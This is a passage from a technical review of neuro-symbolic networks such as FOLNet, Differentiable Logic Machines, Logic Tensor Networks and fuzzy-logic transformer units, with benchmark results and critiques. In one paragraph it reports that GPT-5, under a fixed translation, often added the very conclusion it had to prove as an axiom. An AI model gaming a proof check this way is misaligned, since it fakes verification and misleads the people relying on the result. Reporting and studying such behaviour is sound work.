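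The amount stored per pair matters, as does the choice of operators. When the network kept all seven operators but stored only 12 numbers per pair instead of 64, the average fell from 87.7 to 85.6, although the network had almost as many parameters.

FOLNet's advantage shrank as the models and the training data grew. RoBERTa is a transformer with the same design as BERT and a better training procedure. When both networks trained on 16 gigabytes of text, the base FOLNet led the base RoBERTa by 4.4 points on GLUE. With 160 gigabytes each (from different collections), the lead was 2.8 points for the base versions and 1.7 points for the large ones, where FOLNet had 437 million parameters and RoBERTa had 356 million. Part of the decline may be because scores near 90 leave less room for improvement. Even so, the large FOLNet roughly matched a transformer with 3.9 billion parameters on MNLI and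 on SQuAD 2.0, which tests question answering about a passage.

### Logic puzzles and family stories

FOLIO tests first-order reasoning more directly. Each problem consists of several English premises and a conclusion, and the network must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. In one example, the premises are that there are six kinds of wild turkey, that Tom is a wild turkey, and that he doesn't belong to five of the kinds, so he must belong to the sixth. Chen fine-tuned each FOLNet on 1,004 such problems and tested it on 204.

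| | Base, 16 GB of text | Base, 160 GB | Large, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLNet | 64.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| Transformer | 57.8% (BERT) | 64.7% (RoBERTa) | 67.7% (RoBERTa) |

Chen's text gives the large model's lead as 3.9 points, but the scores differ by 2.9, or six of the 204 problems. In the middle column, RoBERTa is ahead by one problem. Chance alone could easily produce differences this small, since the 95% margin of error for a single score is about six points.

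*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked the same part of FOLIO by hand and corrected 17 wrong answers, or 8.4% of the total. This is nearly three times the difference between the two large models' scores, measured in problems, so the test is also too imprecise to separate them reliably. FOLNet's results on FOLIO are therefore weak evidence of better logical reasoning. The GLUE results are much stronger evidence that the binary branch is useful, because they come from a controlled comparison with far more test questions.

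Chen also fine-tuned the base model on CLUTRR, the test of family relationships, this time with the facts written as a story instead of given as labels on pairs of people. FOLNet beat BERT by 8 to 41 points on chains longer than those in training, and by 54 to 81 points on chains of the lengths seen in training. BERT must therefore have scored at most 46% on the familiar lengths, and at most 19% in the worst case. Since BERT had not learned the basic task, this comparison shows little about which model generalizes better. The comparison with a graph network is more informative. FOLNet beat it by 10 to 20 points on chains of ten, even though the graph network received the relationships directly and FOLNet had to extract them from the story.

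### The cost of storing pairs

For a text of T tokens, the base model uses T × 768 numbers in its unary branch and T² × 64 in its binary branch. The binary branch uses T / 12 times as many numbers as the unary branch, so it takes more memory for any text longer than 12 tokens.

| Tokens | Numbers for the tokens | Numbers for the pairs | Pairs ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 98,304 | 1.05 million | 11 |
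| 512 | 393,216 | 16.8 million | 43 |
| 131,072 | 101 million | 1.1 trillion | 10,923 |

FOLNet was pretrained on passages of 128 tokens, for which the pairs take up about two megabytes per layer at two bytes per number. At 131,072 tokens, an ordinary context length for a current language model, the pairs in a single layer would fill 2.2 terabytes, while the tokens would need 0.2 gigabytes. Going back to 12 numbers per pair would cut the memory for pairs by a factor of about five but lose the 2.1 points on GLUE.

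Transformers also compute a score for every pair, but they can work through the pairs in small blocks and discard each score after using it. FOLNet can't do this, because the next layer needs the table. Computing time grows even faster than memory, because trans needs T³ multiplications for each head, about 2 million for 128 tokens and 2 quadrillion for 131,072.

Chen sketches a version that writes text from left to right, as current chatbots do. It needs only the pairs in which the second token does not come after the first, which cuts the memory roughly in half, a small saving compared with a factor of ten thousand. A practical version for long texts would have to keep numbers for only a few of the pairs, as the sparse version of the Neural Logic Machine does for large graphs, and would need a way to decide which pairs matter.

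### How much of FOLNet is logic

FOLNet is described in the terms of logic programming, but much of its machinery is familiar. In the working network, the bool operator is an ordinary feed-forward layer with BERT's activation function, which Chen chose to keep the comparison fair. The inputs are learned vectors, as in any language model. If attention consists of two logical operators, then BERT is also a logic network by the same standard, yet its reasoning is hard to read.

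The training does not push any number towards a meaning that a person could name. The pretraining exercises use only the final unary atoms, not the final table of pairs. Chen suggests an exercise that would use the table, in which the network has to detect from the numbers for two tokens whether someone has swapped them. But even that exercise would not make a number stand for "was born in" or "is the grandfather of". Those names illustrate what the operators could compute, and Chen does not check what any atom in a trained FOLNet means.

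The network's numbers also need not be read as log-odds. Any real number can be the log-odds of something, and the network computes the same outputs however its numbers are interpreted. The ablation therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, which is that keeping information about pairs from layer to layer, and chaining it through a third token, improves language representations at this scale. These experiments don't establish whether the pair numbers behave like atoms.

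### Logic gates among the token features

A more recent design puts recognizable logical connectives into a transformer without storing any pairs. Konstantoulas, Loi and Sgarbas (2026), in *Predicate Neuron*, describe a unit with two inputs, a and b, between 0 and 1, and a single trainable number, θ, that selects what the unit computes:

- if θ is below 0.25, "and", computed as ab;
- if θ is between 0.25 and 0.75, "or", computed as a + b − ab;
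- if θ is 0.75 or more, "exactly one of the two", computed as a + b − 2ab.

A small change in θ usually leaves the selected operation the same, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. The researchers solve this by computing the gradient for θ as if the unit had output a blend of all three operations, with the most weight on the one nearest to θ. "Or" is placed between the other two because its truth table is closer to each of theirs than theirs are to each other. The unit has no "not", so the layer before it must supply any negated inputs.

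In the language experiment, these units joined the feed-forward part of a small transformer. That part first computed 128 values between 0 and 1, fed them to the units in twos, and used the results to strengthen or weaken its ordinary output. Two versions of the model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million tokens:

| | With predicate neurons | Without |
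|---|---|---|
| Loss (average of ten runs) | 3.819 ± 0.034 | 3.869 ± 0.089 |
| Perplexity | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Parameters | 2.92 million | 2.83 million |
| Training time | 3,134 seconds | 2,479 seconds |

The improvement is small and uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a gap this large between two equally good designs would occur by chance about one time in eight. The version with predicate neurons also had 3% more parameters and trained for 26% longer. Both models have under 3 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how predicate neurons would affect a large model.

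These units are easier to read than anything in FOLNet, at least in small networks. In a toy problem with a function that changes abruptly at −200 and 200, Konstantoulas and colleagues looked at the trained weights and identified one input as "x is larger than −200". The name is approximate, as they acknowledge, because the weights make that input cross 0.5 at about −160. They have not yet measured whether the units make a network easier to explain. In the transformer, the two inputs of a readable gate would still be unnamed learned features. Despite the word "predicate", the units combine features of one token at a time. They have no quantifiers or binary atoms, so they couldn't express the grandparent rule without help from attention.

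### Writing relations into the text

In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026), Leslie Valiant proposes making the relations in a text explicit before the network processes it. A separate program first finds the relations, then splits each binary relation into two unary ones. For "Bob insulted Joe", it attaches the token Insulted¹ to Bob and Insulted² to Joe, meaning "did the insulting" and "received the insult". A text of N tokens grows to hN tokens, where h is the size of the block of tokens attached to each original one. Valiant hopes to keep h at 10 or less. At h = 10, a text of 131,072 tokens would become about 1.3 million tokens, whereas a table for a single binary relation, covering every pair of tokens, would have 17 billion entries.

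His example of a rule is that z takes revenge on x if x insulted somebody whom z likes:

Revenges(z, x) ← Insulted(x, y) and Likes(z, y)

After the recoding, the body is true if the text contains a token with Insulted¹, a token with Likes¹, and a token with both Insulted² and Likes². For any particular choice of positions, this is an "and" of four simple conditions, and joining these "and"s with "or" covers every possible choice. Valiant proved in the 1980s that a computer can learn such formulas from examples in a reasonable time, as long as each "and" has few conditions. His new proposition extends this to a core class of relational rules. The body of such a rule is an "and" of relations, or several of these joined by "or", and every extra variable means "there is some". Each "and" has as many conditions as its relations have arguments in total, which here is 2 + 2 = 4.

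The proposition holds only for texts in which no relation occurs more than once, and in a long text most of the common relations occur many times. Suppose that Sue likes Joe and Joan likes Bill. Sue and Joan both get Likes¹, and Joe and Bill both get Likes². These atoms would be the same if Sue liked Bill and Joan liked Joe, so when Bob insults Joe, the formula predicts that both Sue and Joan will take revenge. A network with one vector per person can't tell Ann's grandchild from a stranger's because it loses the same information.

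Valiant does not consider this a serious problem. He argues that a real learning system would learn some function other than that exact formula, one that passes tests on real text. The system could also decline to predict relations wherever one occurs repeatedly. The first reply is reasonable, since word order and the other tokens in a block often reveal who likes whom, but accepting it means losing the guarantee that made the scheme attractive.

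One advantage of the recoding over FOLNet is that the model would also output relation tokens, so the relations it had worked out would remain available, in readable form, when it generated the next word. An ordinary transformer with ten times as many tokens has to compute a hundred times as many attention scores, so Valiant is counting on the clearer input to make a method that needs less computation good enough. The paper reports no experiments, and its proposal depends entirely on the first program finding the relations correctly.

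### How current language models do on the same tests

FOLNet's best score on FOLIO, 70.6%, is no longer high. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on a revised version of nearly the same problems. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove their answers where they could. Counting only the problems for which each model's code ran, GPT-5 was right on 85.3% and DeepSeek-R1 on 86.6%. On a second test, Multi-LogiEval, they scored 72.2% and 70.5%.

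In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five smaller or faster models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives the averages for three ways of answering. ProverQA is a newer test, and its hard problems take six to nine steps.

| | Answer only | Short written reasoning | With a theorem prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.0% | 80.9% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA, hard problems | 65.4% | 65.0% | 78.8% |

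These models are far larger than FOLNet and were pretrained on far more text. Their scores show that transformers overtook FOLNet through scale, but not which design is better at equal size. Scale alone does not guarantee a good score. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), a language model with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the base FOLNet, scored 49.7% on FOLIO. Training on ProverQA raised its score to 62.8%, still slightly below FOLNet's 64.2%, though FOLNet had the advantage of training on FOLIO itself.

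Reported scores also vary a lot between studies. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) reports 69% on FOLIO for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Claude 4.7, well below the scores of the weaker models above. The same table lists GPT-5.4 at 5% on a quantitative test, so how the answers were marked may explain some of the low scores.

FOLIO has little use left for comparing strong models. Because 8.4% of the original answers are wrong, a perfect reasoner would score only about 92%. Brunello and colleagues also found mistakes in 42.5% of the logical formulas that accompany the English sentences. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports similar problems and uses a theorem prover to repair them. According to *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), FOLIO depends more on interpreting language and on common sense than more controlled tests do, so a high score reflects more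 than logical ability.

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of 2,880 problems, which a program generated and a theorem prover checked. The problems take 5 to 20 steps of reasoning and include up to 20 irrelevant rules as distractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the eight models tested, but accuracy fell as the chains of reasoning got longer and the rules more complicated. The test uses only unary predicates, so it can measure how many steps a model can follow but not how well the model handles relations between objects, which is where binary atoms should help.

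The largest gains in these results come from explicit logic outside the network. In Canoğlu and Qara's method, a language model proposes a proof and lists the premises behind each step. It then translates each step into first-order logic, and a theorem prover checks the step. If the model's answer was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the conclusion, or its negation, from the premises and the steps that passed. Over four tests, this corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 right answers wrong. The atoms have names and the proofs are readable because the model writes both as text.

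Even a valid proof supports an answer only if the translation is correct. Kim and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the model had to commit to a translation and then prove its answer without changing that translation. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of about 900 attempts, and in more than half of those the added axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, and the proof then succeeded without revealing the error.

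## Networks trained so that a logic program can be printed

Zimmer and colleagues designed the Differentiable Logic Machine to handle large worlds, as a Neural Logic Machine does, and to print its rules, as ∂ILP does. A Neural Logic Machine's rules are hidden in its weights, and ∂ILP needs too much memory for harder tasks. The Differentiable Logic Machine uses the same truth tables as a Neural Logic Machine but replaces the small network in each layer with logic gates, and training determines which predicates each gate receives. During training, a gate receives a blend of many predicates. To leave a symbolic program, each blend must be replaced with a single predicate. This step is called *hardening*, and it causes most of the problems in networks of this kind.

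### Gates that choose their inputs

Each layer first expands, reduces and permutes the previous layer's tables, as in a Neural Logic Machine. This produces a list of candidate predicates P₁, …, Pₙ. A gate has two slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of the candidates:

Q = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

The second slot, Q′, has its own weights. The weights in a slot are positive and sum to 1, because the machine calculates them from trainable scores θ with a softmax:

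wᵢ = exp(θᵢ / τ) / (exp(θ₁ / τ) + … + exp(θₙ / τ))

A lower temperature τ puts more of the slot's weight on the highest-scoring candidate. If two candidates score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 0.5.

The gates then combine the two slots, cell by cell:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Conjunction ("and"), in half of the gates | Q × Q′ |
| Disjunction ("or"), in the other half | Q + Q′ − Q × Q′ |
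| Negation | 1 − P |
| Preservation | "And" gates can also choose the constant True, and "or" gates the constant False |

In half of the gates of each kind, the first slot selects from negated candidates. Preservation allows a predicate to pass through a layer unchanged, since "p and True" equals p. The reduction step still computes the quantifiers as minimums and maximums.

The machine assigns weights to predicates, whereas ∂ILP assigns them to whole rules. With 64 candidates, a gate with two slots needs 128 weights (130 with the constants). Assigning a weight to every possible pair of candidates would require 2,016.

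### Pushing each slot towards one predicate

Nothing in ordinary training pushes the weights to 0 or 1, and a blend of predicates can solve a task that no single predicate can. Suppose the right answer is "true" whenever at least two of three predicates are true. A slot that gives each predicate a weight of 1/3 outputs at least 2/3 in those cases and at most 1/3 in the others, so rounding the output always gives the right answer. Hardening keeps only one of the three predicates, which gives the wrong answer in two of the eight possible cases.

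Zimmer and colleagues use three methods to steer training away from such blends. They lower the temperature during training, from 1 to about 0.5 in the family and graph tasks. They add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the scores, which keeps changing the proportions of a blend but has little effect on a slot where one score is much higher than the rest. They also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They reduce the noise and the dropout almost to zero by the end of training.

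To extract the program, they keep the predicate with the highest weight in each slot and replace the fuzzy gates with Boolean ones. They then work backwards from the output and discard every predicate it doesn't depend on.

All three methods helped. The table shows the share of training runs whose printed rules scored 100% on test problems, averaged over the family and graph tasks.

| Training method | Successful runs |
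|---|---|
| Plain softmax, no noise | 58% |
| Noise and dropout that never fade | 68% |
| No dropout | 70% |
| Gaussian noise instead of Gumbel noise | 80% |
| Full method | 95% |

### What the printed programs contain

After simplification, the program for grandparents has three rules. In this notation, IsSon(a, b) means that b is a son of a.

IsChild(a, b) ← IsSon(a, b) or IsDaughter(a, b)

Link(a, b, c) ← IsChild(c, a) and IsChild(b, c)

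IsGrandparent(a, b) ← there is a c such that Link(a, b, c)

A person b is a grandparent of a if b has a child c and c has a child a. A reader can see that this rule is correct for families of any size. The raw program had seven rules, with repetitions such as "p and p", and the researchers named the invented predicates.

The program for "has a father" actually checks whether a person has a mother. Of its nine rules, the last three only copy an earlier result, and the other six amount to "a has a father or a mother, and a has a mother". Every run still scored 100% on this task, so the generated families must list either both of a person's parents or neither. Testing on more families of this kind would never reveal the mistake, but a reader of the program can find it in a few minutes.

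Longer programs take more effort to read. The one for uncles has 14 rules, and one of its invented predicates is always false because it requires b both to be a's mother and not to be a's mother. As a result, five of the rules have no effect on the answer, which a reader has to work out before looking for the rules that matter.

### Success rates, time and memory

Evans and Grefenstette did not release the code for ∂ILP, so Zimmer and colleagues could not measure its success rate, speed or memory use. For these comparisons, they used dNL-ILP, another differentiable logic programming system that prints its rules. The next table gives the share of ten runs that solved all the training problems.

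| Task | dNL-ILP | Neural Logic Machine | Differentiable Logic Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncle | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Maternal great uncle | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 32% | 86% | 95% |

In its best runs, the Differentiable Logic Machine scored 100% on all ten tasks, including those with larger families and graphs, so hardening did not measurably reduce its accuracy on them.

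The printed program is also cheaper to run. These are the time and memory for the grandparent task:

| | Training | Testing, 100 people | Testing, 130 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| dNL-ILP | 201 s, 30 MB | 464 s, 1,994 MB | 1,247 s, 4,964 MB |
| Neural Logic Machine | 1,357 s, 70 MB | 17 s, 6,093 MB | Out of memory |
| Differentiable Logic Machine | 1,629 s, 382 MB | 10 s, 1,002 MB | 19 s, 2,161 MB |

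Training takes longer than for a Neural Logic Machine and uses over five times as much memory. After training, the program saves time and memory because it computes only the few predicates it needs.

Hardening reduced performance much more in tasks that require a series of actions, although the printed program for sorting still solved every problem, with both 10 and 50 numbers. In path finding, the soft network solved every problem, but the best printed program solved only 72.8% with 10 nodes and 24.4% with 50. In the blocks world, the soft network also succeeded, but the researchers could not obtain a working program through trial-and-error training.

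They blame the curriculum of gradually harder lessons. If the weights harden during an early lesson, the program probably works only for small problems, and the nearly fixed weights can hardly learn from the next lesson. If the weights stay soft until the end, the finished network is hard to turn into a program. They partly solved this by hardening one machine, freezing it, and training another on top of it that could use all its predicates, which produced the path-finding program. For the blocks world, they also had to train the machine to copy a working teacher instead of learning by trial and error, and the program needed four stacked machines of eight layers each.

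### Why soft logic resists hardening

The gradients explain why nearly hard weights learn so slowly. Take "p and q", computed as a product, where p = σ(u) and q = σ(v). Here σ is the sigmoid function, and u and v are scores that training can adjust. The effect of a small change in u on the product is

σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)) × σ(v)

| u | v | p × q | Slope for u | Slope for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
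| 5 | 5 | 0.987 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.0066 | 0.000044 | 0.0066 |
| −5 | −5 | 0.000045 | 0.000044 | 0.000044 |

In the last row, both inputs are confidently false. If they should be true, each must rise a long way, but each gets a signal about 2,800 times weaker than in the first row. This is because the sigmoid is nearly flat at −5, and multiplying by the other input, which is close to zero, shrinks the slope further.

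A logarithm removes most of this problem at a network's output. The slope of log(p × q) with respect to u is 1 − σ(u), which is 0.993 at u = −5. But a gate several layers below the output has no logarithm, and the small slopes of successive gates multiply.

The weights in a slot behave the same way. With two candidates, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature. The slope of a weight w is proportional to w(1 − w), which is about 36 times smaller at w = 0.993 than at w = 0.5. Training can therefore hardly change a slot once one candidate's weight is close to 1. Zimmer and colleagues had this difficulty with their lessons.

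Sometimes the gradient for a choice is zero even though the weights are soft. In families where everyone has both parents or neither, "has a father" and "has a mother" are true of the same people. Every blend of the two gives the same answers, so the training examples don't favor either, and hardening keeps whichever happens to have the higher score.

"For all" over many objects can have an even weaker gradient. If it is computed as the product of n values, the gradient for each value is the product of the other n − 1. When every value is 0.9, this gradient is 0.39 with 10 objects, 0.0057 with 50 and 0.00003 with 100. The Łukasiewicz version has zero gradient once the values' shortfalls from 1 add up to more than 1. For 10 values picked at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a nonzero gradient is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. The minimum, which the Differentiable Logic Machine uses,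 has a gradient of 1 for the lowest value and 0 for the others.

Van Krieken and colleagues analysed a large collection of fuzzy operators in this way and concluded that many of them, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for learning. In their experiments, the combinations of operators that learned best did not obey the usual laws of logic. This is a problem for hardening, which replaces each soft operator with the logical one it is supposed to resemble.

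### When a person supplies the formula

Two well-known designs have a person write the formula instead of searching for it. In a Logic Tensor Network, the formula is part of the training objective. Someone might write "if x is a parent of z and z is a parent of y, then x is a grandparent of y". The network represents "parent" and "grandparent" as functions of the features of two people, and training adjusts these functions to make the formula as true as possible over the available people and to fit any labelled examples.

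The main version by Badreddine and colleagues softens "for all" to

1 − (average of (1 − x)ᵏ)^(1/k)

where x runs over the truth values and k is a number the user chooses. With nine values of 1 and one of 0.1, this gives 0.91 for k = 1, where it is the plain average, 0.72 for k = 2 and 0.39 for k = 6. A larger k brings it closer to the minimum of 0.1, but also concentrates the gradient on the worst cases.

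The way "if" is computed can also cause a problem. One common formula for "if p then q" is 1 − p + pq. For most sets of three people, both p and q should be false, so suppose both are 0.1. Lowering p then raises the formula's truth value nine times as much as raising q by the same amount. The network can therefore satisfy the formula mostly by predicting that people are not parents, without learning much about grandparents. Van Krieken and colleagues found a strong imbalance of this kind and designed new versions of "if" to reduce it.

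Logical Neural Networks, which Riegel and colleagues introduced in 2020, build the formula into the network itself. Each atom and each connective has its own neuron, so the wiring follows the structure of the formula. A neuron for "x and y" computes

β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. With all three parameters equal to 1, this is the Łukasiewicz "and". Training can then change the weights to make one input matter more than the other.

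Each neuron also keeps a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean "unknown", which a single number can't distinguish from "half true". The network passes bounds up from the atoms to the formula and back down. For example, if a rule "if p then q" is at least 0.8 true and p is at least 0.9 true, then q must be at least 0.7 true. If other evidence has put the upper bound of q at 0.3, the bounds cross, which indicates a contradiction. Training penalizes such crossings.

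These two designs give people something other than a learned program to read. A Logic Tensor Network gives the degree to which its learned predicates satisfy a formula. A person has to write that formula, whether it was used in training or is new, and the predicates themselves remain ordinary neural networks. A Logical Neural Network gives the original formula with new weights, along with bounds for every part of it.

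Those weights can make the formula misleading. With β = 1 and weights of 1 and 0.2, the neuron labelled "x and y" outputs 0.8 when x is true and y is false. Riegel and colleagues constrain the weights so that each neuron stays close to its connective when the inputs are clearly true or clearly false. But Leandro (2026) points out in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* that the weights never become whole numbers. A neuron therefore need not match its connective exactly.

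### Rounding the weights to −1, 0 and 1

Leandro's own networks have to learn their formulas. Each neuron adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and the constant has the right value, the neuron is exactly a Łukasiewicz connective. For instance, x + y − 1 is "x and y", x + y is "x or y", and 1 − x + y is "if x then y". The network then matches its formula exactly, so the hard part is getting the weights to these values, which Leandro calls crystallization.

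Leandro compared three methods:

- A second-order training method makes large, well-aimed steps and often ends near whole numbers, but with no guarantee.
- Straight-through estimation uses rounded weights to compute the output but adjusts hidden, unrounded weights as if no rounding had happened.
- A penalty proportional to w²(1 − w²), which is zero only at −1, 0 and 1, pulls each weight towards one of those values, while a second penalty favours 0.

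The last two methods crystallized all 60 of their runs on six real data sets, and the first crystallized 39. But a network with whole-number weights could still encode the wrong formula. In a test with two known formulas, straight-through estimation crystallized every time, yet its average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.27 for the first formula and 0.55 for the second. The second-order method recovered the first formula exactly in one of ten runs and the second in five. On five of the six real data sets, each network trained with the penalty gave the same answer for every input.

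The clearest success was on MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots with various body shapes and jacket colours. In one run, the second-order method produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each term stands for one particular shape or colour. The formula describes the network exactly and classified 97.2% of the 432 test cases correctly. Under the problem's true rule, from 1991, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it is holding a sword. The formula appears to be the first part of this rule alone. The second part adds only the 12 octagonal robots with a green jacket and a sword, which make up 2.8% of the test cases, the same share that the formula misclassified. Leandro attributes these errors to wrong labels, but the problem's creators put wrong labels only in the training examples.

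These networks handle only single features of one robot or patient at a time. They have no variables or quantifiers, and Leandro leaves open whether the method can be extended to include them.

### Rules from raw sequences and images

When the input is raw data, a network must find its atoms as well as its rules. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) presents NeurRL, a system for sequences of measurements such as heartbeats. It cuts each sequence into short pieces, sorts the pieces into a few clusters, and divides the sequence into about ten regions. The atoms have the form "pattern 2 occurs in region 1". One rule learned from heart recordings amounts to "the signal falls between steps 15 and 25 and rises between steps 30 and 40". Of the recordings that fit this rule, 83% belonged to the right class.

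Each node in the rule network takes a weighted average of the atoms, subtracts 0.5, replaces negative results with 0, and doubles what is left. If two atoms have weights of 0.5 each, the node outputs 1 when both are true and 0 when only one is, so it computes "and" exactly. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it outputs 0.4 when only the first atom is true. To print a rule, Gao and colleagues multiply the weights of successive layers and keep every atom above a threshold. When only the first atom is true, the printed rule gives 0 if the threshold keeps both atoms and 1 if it keeps only the first, so neither rule matches the network's output of 0.4. Thresholds can produce unsound rules from graph networks in much the same way.

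NeurRL is a rare case where the same paper reports accuracy before and after this step for many data sets:

| Data set | Network | Printed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 100% | 96.4% |
| ECG | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| Gun point | 87.3% | 76.0% |
| Italian power demand | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Lighting7 | 87.8% | 73.7% |
| Average of 13 data sets | 89.1% | 84.2% |

The rules did worse than the network on 12 of the 13 data sets. The true gap may be larger, because Gao and colleagues used precision on the test data to choose which rules to keep.

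*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system, γILP, which learns rules with variables from images. It groups similar images into clusters without using labels, then learns rules about the relations between them. Given handwritten digits and facts about which digit follows which, it found complete and correct rules for "odd", "even", "less than" and "comes just before". It did not find complete rules for divisibility by three and by five within the time limit, because those rules need at least four and six variables respectively. GPT-5 found complete rules for all six tasks, even with the names of the relations replaced by random strings.

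In another test, γILP learned rules to describe pictures of coloured shapes. It had to invent the predicates in these rules, and a language model then named them from examples. This worked for "contains something red" and "contains a triangle". The third kind of picture had two pairs of matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours. The invented predicate had a sensible name, but the final rule required only two objects with the same shape and different colours, so it also accepted some pictures of the wrong kind.

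### A formula that exists but that nobody has printed

*Learning Description Logic Formulas via Gradient Descent* (Dornhege, 2026) presents the Neural Description Logic Machine, which stores only unary and binary predicates. A built-in operation joins two binary predicates through a third object, as the grandparent rule does, so the machine needs no tables for triples. Its weights stay soft, but a theorem guarantees that every network in the strict version, which uses minimums and maximums, is equivalent to some formula of a *description logic*, one of a family of logics for describing objects and the relations between pairs of them. The network and the formula give the same answers in every finite world.

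Dornhege leaves it to future work to turn a trained network into such a formula, and the proof gives no practical method. It groups pairs of objects that the network can't tell apart into classes, then combines the formulas for those classes. With two binary predicates as input, there are at most 4 classes at the start. After one layer, the joining operation alone allows up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and after a second layer, up to 2 to the power of about 4.3 billion. A particular network might have a short formula, but this construction would not find it.

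The experiments also suggest that networks are harder to train when their values are restricted to look like truth values. Dornhege tested the networks on 18 kinds of puzzle about rows of coloured cells, giving them three examples of each. The best strict network solved 13 kinds when its values could take any size, but only 10 when a sigmoid kept them between 0 and 1. In the version that uses sums instead of minimums and maximums, the best scores were 10 without the sigmoid and 0 with it. Saturated gradients are a likely reason for the lower scores with the sigmoid.

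For comparison, Dornhege wrote a program that lists short formulas and keeps those that fit the examples. It solved 14 of the 18 kinds of puzzle, one more than the best network, and its formulas needed no hardening. But the number of possible formulas grows so quickly with their length that the program could search only a limited part of the logic, a problem gradient descent was supposed to solve.

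## Measurements inside a language model with fuzzy-logic units

None of those printed programs came from a network trained on general text. A less ambitious approach is to build fuzzy logic into a language model, leave it soft, and measure how the trained model uses it. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) replaced a quarter of each feed-forward layer in a 12-layer transformer with units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B". Oskin devotes much of the paper to checking what the trained units mean, which Chen did not do for the atoms in a trained FOLNet, and finds far less logic than the design allows.

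### Two outputs from each pair of operands

An ordinary unit in these feed-forward layers takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a token's vector and applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost 0. The logical units come in pairs that share two operands, A and B. Each operand is also a weighted sum of the token's vector x, but a sigmoid σ keeps it between 0 and 1:

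A = σ(w_A · x) and B = σ(w_B · x)

The pair has two outputs:

"A and B" = A × B

"A and not B" = A × (1 − B)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the outputs are 0.72 and 0.18. As in any transformer, a final set of unrestricted weights turns the outputs of all the units into a change to the token's vector. Each layer has 2,304 GELU units and 384 pairs. A pair has as many weights as two GELU units, so the model has the same 125 million parameters as the ordinary transformer Oskin compared it with.

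The two outputs of a pair always add up to A. If B stays at 0.5 for every token, both outputs equal half of A, and the pair acts as one ordinary sigmoid unit. Training can therefore produce a layer of logical units that does no logic, without damaging the model.

### A fading memory for earlier tokens

Grammar often depends on what came earlier. The word "than", for example, usually follows a comparative such as "more". A pair of logical units can't check for this by itself, because its only input is the current token's vector. Oskin therefore built further versions of the model with quantifier units. Each one computes a value M for the token at position t, again with a sigmoid, and combines it with a memory of earlier tokens in two ways:

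E_t = max(M_t, γ × E_{t−1})

P_t = (1 − λ) × M_t + λ × P_{t−1}

E is a soft version of "there is an earlier token with this property". If γ were 1, E would be the highest value of M so far. P is a running average that favours recent tokens. Each unit has its own γ and λ, which start near 0.99 and change during training.

Training made the memories so short that these units compute something closer to "this happened just now" than to "there exists". The median half-life of E is 1.5 tokens. At that rate, a value of 0.95 drops to 0.60 after one token, 0.38 after two and 0.06 after six. Oskin writes that every unit forgets within a few tokens. That is true of nearly all of them, but about one in 1,500 has a half-life above 6.6 tokens, and the longest half-life is 18 tokens.

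M is a one-place predicate and the quantifiers range over positions in the text, so a unit can express "a comparative came recently" but not "x is a parent of y". Oskin leaves relations between tokens to attention.

### A tie on prediction and a deficit in grammar

After one epoch (one pass through about 9 billion tokens of web text), the model with logical pairs had a perplexity of 19.11, compared with 19.00 for the ordinary transformer. After two epochs, the perplexities were 18.36 and 18.32. These differences are small enough to count as a tie. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) later trained the ordinary transformer eight times from different random starts. Five runs reached perplexities between 19.00 and 19.65 after one epoch, and the other three failed, ending between 21.6 and 39.5.

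The grammar scores differed more. They come from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and measure how often the model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability.

| | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| With logical pairs | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| Adding quantifiers that never forget | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Adding quantifiers that learn to forget | 80.0% | 80.0% |
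| The same, with a learned volume control per layer | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The best version with quantifiers did not trail the ordinary transformer after one epoch. The ordinary transformer then improved, and after two epochs the model trailed it by 1.3 points with quantifiers and 3.3 points without them.

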